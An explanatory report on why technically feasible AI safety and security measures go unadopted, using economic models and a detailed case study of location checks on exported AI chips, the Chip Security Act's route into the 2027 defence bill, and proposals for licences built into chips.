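# Why technically feasible AI safety and security measures go unadopted

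## What counts as feasible and adopted, and five explanations for the gap

Engineers can already build, or nearly build, several measures that would make artificial intelligence (AI) safer or more secure, but companies and governments make little use of them. These measures include checks on where exported AI chips end up, usage limits built into the chips, strong protection of trained models against theft, identity checks by sellers of computing power, watermarks in AI-written text, and records of how an image or video was made. Slow adoption of known precautions is a familiar puzzle outside AI too, and ice hockey provides a well-known example.

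In 1969 Ted Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a serious head injury from a hockey stick. Helmets existed, but players went without them. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) quotes a 1969 *Newsweek* article in which one player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to. Others admitted to vanity, or thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. The National Hockey League did not make helmets compulsory until 1979, and then only for players who entered the league after June 1 of that year. Going by the figures in Puck Junk's *Helmet Holdouts* (2019), about 70 percent of players already wore one by then, so many had changed without waiting for the rule.

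An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models, such as the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that AI chips, unlike gaming GPUs, have high memory bandwidth and special features for AI work. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones to China, so it matters where those chips are. Cloud computing means renting computing power over a network. A customer can train a model on thousands of rented chips, and the seller may know little about who the customer is.

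Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model learns in training. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing power, but the result is a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model.

### Feasible and adopted

A measure counts as feasible if engineers have shown it working in a product or prototype, or have produced a detailed engineering design for it. These kinds of evidence are not equally strong. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes how a small team of generalist software engineers built a prototype that located an Nvidia H100, then the company's flagship AI chip, using off-the-shelf software and a few weeks' work. The prototype shows that chip location can work, but not how well it would work across a very large number of chips when some owners want to cheat.

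People with a stake in the answer also disagree about what is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking mandates in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's recollection. The two statements also conflict less than they seem to, since a company may be able to build something that nobody has tried at scale.

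Adoption means use in practice, and it comes in four steps. A company or government first promises the measure, then offers it as an option, then turns it on by default. Finally, a law or contract requires the measure, and someone enforces the requirement.

A promise to use a safety measure should not count as using it, because promises are easy to make and hard to check. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House in 2023 and 2024, which included protecting their unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence of each. The average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent on weight security, where eleven companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers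 found no public evidence. Some firms may have good reason to keep their defences quiet, and a few of the signatories hardly develop models at all. But without public evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept its promise.

An optional setting works poorly for most of these measures because they protect someone other than the person who would switch them on, and the people they should catch will leave them off. A smuggler will not volunteer a chip's location, and a student who wants to pass off an AI-written essay will not turn on a watermark.

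One measure can be at several steps of adoption at once. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an invisible watermark for text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. In the EU, the watermark is a response to a legal duty under the AI Act, as *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* explains. Developers anywhere who build on OpenAI's models can choose to use it, according to Sharma (2026) in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, but ordinary ChatGPT users outside the EU do not get it at first.

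Even a legal requirement can have little effect without enforcement. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares US security regimes in industries from nuclear power to payment cards. The electricity industry's standards for the grid were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them until a 2005 law introduced penalties. In health care, the rules on patient data are mandatory, but the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. The legal authority for the security rules for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

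### Whose losses count

Much of the economics starts from the externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), a primer for the International Monetary Fund, describes the standard case, pollution. A factory owner weighs the factory's own costs and profits but not the neighbours' health, so the factory produces too much. Security also benefits people other than the company that buys it, so companies buy too little.

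In an invented example, an AI company can spend $50 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of its model weights being stolen by five percentage points. The theft would cost the company $400 million and other people $2 billion. The company's expected gain from the precaution is 5 percent of $400 million, or $20 million, so it would decline even if it were careful and well informed. Society as a whole, including the company, would gain 5 percent of $2.4 billion, or $120 million, which leaves $70 million after paying for the precaution.

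If cost is the barrier, companies should adopt a measure when its price falls, even without a new law. The invented company buys the precaution as soon as it costs less than $20 million. That cost has to include delay and engineers' time as well as equipment, since Mitch and colleagues point out that AI developers in a race may see security as slowing them down. A prototype built in a few weeks is therefore weak evidence that a measure is cheap to run.

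If liability is the barrier, companies should adopt a measure once they have to pay for more of the harm to outsiders, even if its price stays the same. Suppose a legal duty of care made the company liable for $600 million of the outsiders' $2 billion loss. Its own exposure would rise to $1 billion, and 5 percent of that is $50 million, so it would break even. In this case, shifting any more than 30 percent of the outsiders' loss to the company would be enough. A subsidy of slightly more than $30 million would also work. The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 to tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others, and by the same logic a government should pay those who produce benefits for others.

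Private bargaining looks unpromising here as an alternative to state action. Ronald Coase famously argued in 1960 that the people affected can sometimes strike a bargain themselves, without the state. In the example, outsiders stand to gain $100 million from the precaution, so they could pay the company $31 million to take it and both sides would come out ahead. Helbling lists what such a bargain needs: clear property rights, low bargaining costs and no hidden information. But the future victims of a stolen model don't know that they will be victims, and they can't inspect the company's security.

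### When rivals have to move together

The company in that example had no competitors. Suppose instead that two hypothetical companies, A and B, sell similar products, and each can adopt a safety measure that costs it $10 million a year. Each company that adopts the measure slightly increases public trust in AI products, which is worth $15 million a year to both A and B. But the measure irritates users, and if only one company adopts it, users worth $30 million a year move to the other.

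| Gain or loss per year, in millions of dollars | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A +20, B +20 | A −25, B +45 |
| **A does not adopt** | A +45, B −25 | A 0, B 0 |

Company A earns more by not adopting the measure, whatever B does. If B adopts, A earns $45 million by staying out and $20 million by adopting. If B stays out, A earns nothing by staying out and loses $25 million by adopting. B faces the same figures, so neither adopts, and both earn nothing when each could have earned $20 million. Making the measure cheaper would not change this, because even if it were free, a company that adopted alone would lose $15 million. A rule that binds both companies would lead them to adopt, for instance a fine of more than $25 million a year for staying out.

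Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* places it among "collective action problems". It reserves "coordination problem" for cases where people want the same thing but lack information, such as when two friends trying to meet go to different places. In AI policy, "coordination failure" is usually used more loosely and also covers the conflict in the table.

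If coordination failure is the barrier, developers should adopt the measures once a rule binds them and their rivals, provided it covers enough of them. Schelling defined *k* as the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even if everyone else stays out. He used whaling to show how this can fail, because if enough ships hunt without limit, no group of whalers can gain by limiting its own catch. An American rule for AI developers could face the same problem if the foreign rivals it doesn't bind are strong enough.

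Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained its own conduct this way when it rewrote its safety commitments in 2026. The earlier version committed the company to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem" and separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

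A company has an interest in describing a retreat this way. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones set the pace, had not yet arisen. It would be more persuasive evidence if a company tightened its safety commitments once its rivals did, and the policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

### Resistance, and the chance that the refusers are right

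When companies adopt a measure under a rule that binds everyone, it is hard to tell whether a coordination failure had been holding them back, because the rule also penalises refusal. Anthropic has announced text watermarking as well, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Both companies are within reach of the same European law, so coordination failure could explain why both acted, but so could fear of penalties. A better clue is whether the companies wanted the rule beforehand. Hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005). The electricity industry's standards body lobbied for the 2005 law that gave it power to punish its members.

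Chip makers have done the opposite, which points towards political resistance. This is opposition by companies, officials or foreign governments that stops or weakens a rule. If it is the barrier, adoption should follow a shift in power or attention, even when the engineering and price stay the same. IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that senior lawmakers of both parties pressed for tighter controls on chip exports to China in November 2026, after allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive. The allegations did not make chip tracking cheaper or more accurate, so if Congress now passes a tracking bill that has been pending since May 2025, the most likely reason will be the increased attention.

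The reasons opponents give do not fit neatly into one explanation, though. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that industry groups wrote to a House committee calling tracking requirements "burdensome" and saying they could cost too much and might not achieve their purpose. The article adds that Nvidia also worried about losing the trust of overseas customers. The groups were resisting the requirements politically, but their arguments were about cost and doubtful benefit, and they may have been sincere about both.

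Advocates of a measure are most likely to skip the explanation that its benefit is doubtful. In the invented example, the five-percentage-point cut in the chance of theft was an assumption. If the actual cut were two points, the precaution would cost $50 million and gain society $48 million, so the company would be right to decline it even from society's point of view.

If people reject a measure because they doubt its benefit, informed people who would lose nothing by adopting it should reject it too. Such people are hard to find in AI, where those who know a measure well tend to sell it, campaign for it or pay for it. OpenAI describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". That may well be true, but OpenAI also has to build the watermark and keep the users who dislike it. A university or newspaper that understood a measure, could use it for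 free and still declined it would be much stronger evidence that doubt about the benefit is the barrier.

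## Location checks on exported AI chips

Smugglers who bring American AI chips into China usually start with a legal purchase. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips lawfully, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the trade this way to Transformer. The original seller's paperwork is in order because the sale was to a permitted country. To catch the fraud, somebody has to check weeks or months later whether the chips are still where they should be.

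Inspectors can visit a site to confirm that an exported chip is there, or the chip's owner can sign a statement saying where it is. Engineers have also worked out how to check a chip's location remotely, by measuring how long it takes to answer a message. GPS is little use for this because its signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

### How a timing check works

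Delay-based location verification uses a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, a nearby landmark sends it a challenge, which is an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key built in by the manufacturer and sends the signature back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied and that it did so after the challenge arrived. The landmark also records how long the exchange took.

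No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply came back after 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 km round trip, so the chip is at most 600 km from the landmark. Light in ordinary optical fibre travels only about 200 km per millisecond, which would lower the limit to about 400 km. The 600 km limit is safer because an owner could use a microwave link, which is faster than fibre, to get a reply back within 4 milliseconds from a chip more than 400 km away.

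Indirect cable routes, router delays and the time the chip needs to compute its signature all slow its reply, which makes the chip look further away than it is. A smuggler can add more delay, but a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a Singapore landmark, however its owner arranges the network. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply proves much less, because a legitimate chip on a congested network can reply as slowly as a smuggled one.

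The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so that accuracy requires a nearby landmark and very little network delay. Enforcing export controls mostly requires knowing which country a chip is in, and a much rougher estimate is often enough for that. For example, a 600 km circle around Kuala Lumpur contains none of mainland China. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that replied to a landmark there in 4 milliseconds could be in China.

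Anyone who managed to extract a chip's secret key could run the chip in China while an ordinary computer next to the landmark used the key to sign replies in its place. It would be easier to disconnect the chip from the outside network so that it never replies. The missing replies would then be the only evidence, and they would be useful only if an official followed up on them.

The evidence that timing checks work comes mainly from the small H100 prototype described earlier. Its landmarks were servers on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, which suggests that a government could rent landmarks instead of building them. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key.

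Google reportedly tracks chips on a much larger scale. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the company's operations, that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips and others across its data centres for security. But Google owns the chips, the buildings and much of the network, and has no reason to falsify the chips' locations, whereas a check on exported chips has to work even when the owner lies about where they are.

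### Inspections and signed statements

An inspector who walks through a data centre and checks serial numbers against a list can find chips that are switched off or disconnected from the network, and software can't hide missing chips from the inspector. But a visit only shows where the chips are that day, and the owner can ship them out the following week. Inspectors are also scarce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has so few resources that Transformer says a crackdown on smuggling is "almost impossible".

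A signed statement, or attestation, costs almost nothing, but it is only as reliable as the company that signs it. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), put forward in June, is the most detailed proposal in Congress. It would accept attestations from US-headquartered companies, their subsidiaries and others that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable. The American companies would have to certify that they keep continuous control of the chips, including repair and disposal. A big American cloud company with a data centre in Johor could meet that standard, but a three-month-old distributor with a rented office should not be able to.

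Timing checks and inspections work better together. Suppose a buyer has 10,000 chips, and 9,900 of them respond quickly to a nearby landmark server while 100 don't respond. An inspector then has 100 chips to look for instead of 10,000. Timing checks would help BIS most in deciding where to send its few inspectors.

### The smuggling evidence and the first bill

There was already considerable evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taiwan in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer cites a *New York Times* report that vendors at a Shenzhen market were openly selling H100s. Singapore had charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. A *Financial Times* investigation found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China through Southeast Asian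 ports in three months. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be about 33,000 chips. Grunewald said shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at a time.

This evidence establishes that chips were smuggled on a commercial scale, but it does not give a reliable total. Criminal charges still have to be proven in court, and journalists learn only about the smuggling that someone discloses. Routine location checks would help settle the dispute over how much smuggling there is by showing how many exported chips are unaccounted for.

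Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A bipartisan group that included Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a matching bill in the House. The act called for location tracking of exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law but did not specify a method. In July the White House's AI Action Plan told the government to "explore" location verification but did not back a mandate. The same month, the industry groups that called the bill "burdensome" asked Congress to fully review technical feasibility and standards before legislating.

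In 2025 Nvidia also lobbied, with White House backing, against including another export bill, the GAIN AI Act, in the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. Congress left it out of the defence bill. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against it. The figure is Banks's own and concerns his bill, not the Chip Security Act. The episode showed Congress that Nvidia, with White House support, could stop an export measure that had Republican backing.

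In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor how their chips perform across data centres. It could also indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this location capability to Reuters but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Because the software was optional, smugglers could keep their chips' locations from the authorities by not using it.

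### The bill's route into the defence act

The Semiconductor Industry Association's "potentially infeasible" letter of March 2026 did not stop the Chip Security Act in committee. By mid-July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced it and two related bills with significant support from both parties, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). One of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. The committee approved it 42 to 2, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports all three bills. The other related bill, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking machines.

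A bill that passes committee may still not become law, so supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a military policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) asked the leaders of both chambers to add five export-control provisions to it. Huizenga filed the text of his chip security amendment later that month.

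The amendment allows more time than the original 180 days. Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days on which methods it planned to use and what they would cost, propose rules within 270 days and issue final ones within a year. "Chip security mechanisms" would include inspections, attestations, timing checks and any other method that Commerce thought could show with significant confidence that a chip had not been diverted. The department could ask for different methods by region and company, depending on the risk of smuggling.

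The amendment addresses several of the industry's complaints. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a hardware change, or any mechanism that hinders how a chip works. It exempts chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The Secretary could waive the requirements altogether, but only after finding that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left a real problem with foreign chips outside the rules. The Secretary would give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to support the decision.

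Commerce would also gain the power to check where an exported chip is and who owns it, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and make companies supply the information. The final rule could require companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time to resolve faults. Breaking the rules would count as breaking export-control law. If Congress passed that version, location checks would be legally required, with penalties for violations, but companies could comply without using timing checks.

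The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* reported that month that the Senate managers of the defence bill would include all three chip measures in their package of amendments. Beijing objected at once. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move as a new escalation in the two countries' technology rivalry. The White House opposed all three bills in August, Semafor reported, while American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action pressed House leaders to keep them in the defence bill.

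By the second week of November, press reports had alleged that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) linked the allegations to the three measures waiting for the defence bill. Huang disputes that the person worked for China. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later.

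Foster's account of what Nvidia had told him in private also came out on 12 November. He remembered being told "of course we can do this", and took the comment to cover the safeguards in his bill. According to MIT Technology Review, the draft would let a company comply through inspections, attestations or location signals. If the remark referred to all of these options, Nvidia conceded less than it seems, because any large chip company can arrange inspections. Foster has not said publicly which safeguards Nvidia's engineers had in mind, or how well they thought these would work against someone trying to evade them.

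On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States, companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent out their computing power, to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said the free tool would "help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion", according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool combines data that servers report about themselves with the communication delay, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Faisal says it can also track processors for US government audits.

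The order leaves large gaps. Nvidia has not yet imposed the requirement or given a start date. The order covers neoclouds, but the smugglers in Grunewald's account are shell companies and distributors that may never run a data centre. A hundred thousand GPUs is a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Customers who used the tool before the order chose to install it, so their experience is weak evidence of how well it resists owners who want to defeat it.

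Huang answered questions from two House committees on 1 December and from the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He acknowledged to the senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of this. Shortly before the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the three bills to the defence act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time Scott had signalled support. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

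The Chip Security Act was still not law on 5 December 2026, and Congress had not voted on a final text. Faisal, writing the day before, cites a Bloomberg report that negotiators might release the defence package within days. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page had only documents from the House's version. The negotiators can still change the June wording, and details such as the waiver and the place of attestations will determine how much tracking happens. President Trump would also have to sign the bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing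 as high as 65 percent.

### The objections and the replies

Nvidia's main worry is that overseas customers will stop trusting its chips. A government that sees a tracked chip as an American surveillance device might buy from Huawei instead, and the United States would lose both the sale and any chance of tracking the chip. The concern has some basis, since Chinese officials had already questioned Nvidia about the security of its processors. On the day of the Fleet Intelligence order, *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) told German readers what data the tool collects and what firms renting from affected clouds should clarify.

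Supporters answer that a timing check reveals only a rough distance and none of the data on the chip, and that Huawei remains far behind in quality and volume. Huizenga's amendment also calls for Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips that carry the security mechanisms, so a buyer in a country Washington distrusts might get more chips by accepting tracking. Whether this reassures foreign buyers depends on how they feel about American oversight, and engineering arguments may not sway them much. Nvidia's own order will provide better evidence than either side has had so far. If foreign neoclouds accept Fleet Intelligence and keep buying, Nvidia's objection will look much weaker.

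A more technical objection is that location checks could weaken security, because any function that answers outside messages gives attackers something to probe. Nvidia has also argued publicly that kill switches and hidden backdoors in GPUs are a bad idea. Supporters reply that a timing check needs neither. The chip only has to sign a random number, using an identity function that recent Nvidia GPUs already have. The amendment would also require the Commerce Department to look for new vulnerabilities when it reviews possible improvements, starting within two years.

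That reply deals well with the ping but not with the database behind it. A government record of where each exported AI chip is and who uses it would greatly interest foreign spies, and a breach could expose far more than a fault in one chip. The amendment directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it designs stronger mechanisms, but that instruction doesn't specify how officials should protect the record.

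Published cost estimates are low. IAPS researchers think the firmware update could cost less than $1 million to roll out. They would want 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Faisal reports that Nvidia took in $2.4 billion in a single quarter from sales of its less advanced chips in China, and the highest annual server estimate is about half a percent of that. These estimates come from people who favour the measure, and they exclude the time that customers and officials would spend following up failed checks. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be small for a company of Nvidia's size. Lost sales could cost far more than the servers, so the industry's argument about expense depends mostly on its argument about trust.

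The industry's strongest argument is still that nobody has tested the checks at large scale against owners who cheat. A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose American companies have exported a million chips and smugglers have taken 5,000 of them to China. The check flags every smuggled chip, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest because of slow networks and broken equipment. BIS would have 9,950 false alarms and 5,000 real ones to investigate, so about two out of three investigations would find no smuggling.

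Repeating the check would remove many of the false alarms, because a delay caused by congestion, unlike one caused by distance, is temporary. Huizenga's text allows companies time to verify or repair a mechanism before they report a failure, which should also reduce false alarms. Supporters also reject the claim that the timetable is impossible. Opponents point out that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, but a firmware update needs no such change and could take as little as six months, by one IAPS estimate. These are still predictions. The amendment calls for Commerce to estimate how much it would cost to defeat the checks on a large scale, which suggests that its drafters didn't know the amount.

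A location check also has limits that better engineering won't remove. It detects smuggling after the event, and a chip that has reached a data centre in China will probably stay there. The check helps by making the next shipment riskier, for instance because BIS can refuse further sales to a distributor whose last thousand chips stopped responding. It also doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia over the internet, since those chips are where they should be. Commerce's November rule on remote access is aimed at that problem.

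In 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location checks make sense only if the US government "cares about restricting China's chip access", and that this might not last. The government was then loosening some of its controls, and smugglers have less to offer when Chinese companies can buy a chip legally. Faisal's account suggests that Congress is now moving the other way. The US still allows sales of Nvidia's older H200 to China case by case, but the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. A longer ban would make smuggled Blackwells more valuable and strengthen the case for tracking them.

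### What changed in November 2026

The technology did not change much. Engineers had demonstrated a timing check on the H100 in 2025, and Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence almost a year before it ordered anyone to use it. The cost doesn't seem to have changed either. The tool is free to customers, and the cost estimates for firmware and landmarks date from 2025. Nvidia may have had less to lose because it had told investors to expect no revenue from China, but it had mostly worried about customers elsewhere, who now have to install the software.

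The politics changed a great deal after the allegations about Huang appeared around 10 November. Within a month, Nvidia had ordered the tracking and Scott had backed the bills. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the remote-access rule of 16 November the first policy response to the scandal. Nvidia announced its order the day before Huang's first session with House committees. In *Nvidia Makes Foreign Neoclouds Track GPUs With Fleet Intelligence* (Faisal, 2026), Huang presents the programme as a matter of national security and cooperation with Congress. Nvidia may well have been preparing it for longer than three weeks, but the timing is hard to explain without the hearings.

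The scandal was probably only part of the reason the three bills advanced. By July, four months before it broke, they had committee approval and were reportedly in the Senate's defence package. The sponsors had also made the bills more acceptable to the industry by extending the deadline, adding a waiver and allowing inspections or attestations instead of pings. In August the White House still opposed the bills, and Scott had not yet signalled support. The scandal made it politically risky to be seen protecting Nvidia, so its main effect may have been on the last few people who could still have blocked the bills.

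Coordination failure explains little here. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and on 30 November it announced a tracking requirement for its foreign neocloud customers without waiting for a law or for its American competitors. It could have imposed that requirement when it launched the software. The Chip Security Act would not put Nvidia on an equal footing with Huawei either, because an American tracking mandate would not in practice bind Huawei's chip sales. Nvidia acted when refusing became riskier than annoying its customers. That timing is more consistent with political resistance than with technical difficulty or cost.

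## Licences and usage limits built into chips

A location check can show that a smuggled chip has reached China, but it doesn't stop the chip from working there. Some researchers want chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence, or that produce trustworthy records of what they compute. Experts disagree about whether engineers could make these controls strong enough to rely on.

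Two reports from January 2024 set out most of the ideas. They are *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. Both describe offline licensing, in which a chip runs only while it holds a valid licence.

### How an offline licence works

Petrie (2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*) designed a simple version that Nvidia or another chipmaker might add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. A regulator approves a chip's owner and issues a small file for each chip, containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and the number of clock cycles, or basic ticks, the chip may run for. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or just under a week at an assumed 1.7 billion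 cycles a second. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip's firmware holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one.

When the chip starts up, it checks its memory for a licence. It verifies the signature, confirms that the identity number matches its own, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the licence number, so that nobody can reuse the licence, and starts computing. The licence's allowance falls with every clock cycle. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence, and it does not compute if it finds none.

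The owner can receive licences by email and carry them to the chip on a storage device, so the chip never needs an internet connection. A smuggler can avoid a location check by unplugging the network cable, but the licence will still run out.

Firmware is the scheme's weak point, because an owner who could load a different version, or an old one without the licence check, could avoid the licensing entirely. Nvidia's documentation says the H100 accepts only firmware with a valid signature and refuses older versions. Petrie infers from this that the H100 already has the most important security features, but doesn't know how much protected memory is free for recording used licences. If a chip had 100 spare one-time fuses and used one for each weekly licence, the fuses would run out in less than two years. Longer licences would solve that but would also let a stolen chip run for longer.

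Signed firmware can also contain mistakes. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming GPUs, and within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction on one of them. Petrie warns that smugglers could exploit a single faulty firmware release indefinitely on chips that nobody updates.

A later design moves the check into the chip's circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block controls some essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and generates a random number that its next licence must match. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

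### Limits on linking chips, usage reports and sealed boxes

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A chipmaker could restrict such training by letting each chip communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of others, which RAND calls a "fixed set". A buyer could still run finished models on a small group of chips but would struggle to train a large model. BIS once asked for comments on limiting communication outside the group to 1 gigabyte per second, compared with up to 900 gigabytes per second over the H100's fast links.

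Fixed sets, which limit how fast chips can communicate outside a preset group, have become less promising because developers have found ways to train models with far less communication between chips. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though those models are small by current standards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing fixed sets but also warns, in a passage quoted by Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that their long-term value is "increasingly questionable". Ansari also found no published analysis of what speed limit would stop frontier training and still leave room for legitimate scientific computing.

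Usage reports would show what a chip has done but would not restrict its use. The H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses, but engineers built those counters for debugging, and a determined owner could interfere with them. A more secure method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a record of the software and data loaded onto the machine. An auditor can compare the signed record with the developer's logs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that Nvidia's version did not yet work across several servers in April 2025. A developer could also switch off the reporting software while running a forbidden job.

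The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA paid researchers to explore. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the AI chip sits in a sealed box with a small "guarantee processor" that handles all data entering or leaving the chip. The processor could certify that a company trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules that its owners or a group of governments could update. The earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described chips that would check their own compliance with rules that several governments set together. The researchers now think a fully automatic version is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation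 of their sovereignty.

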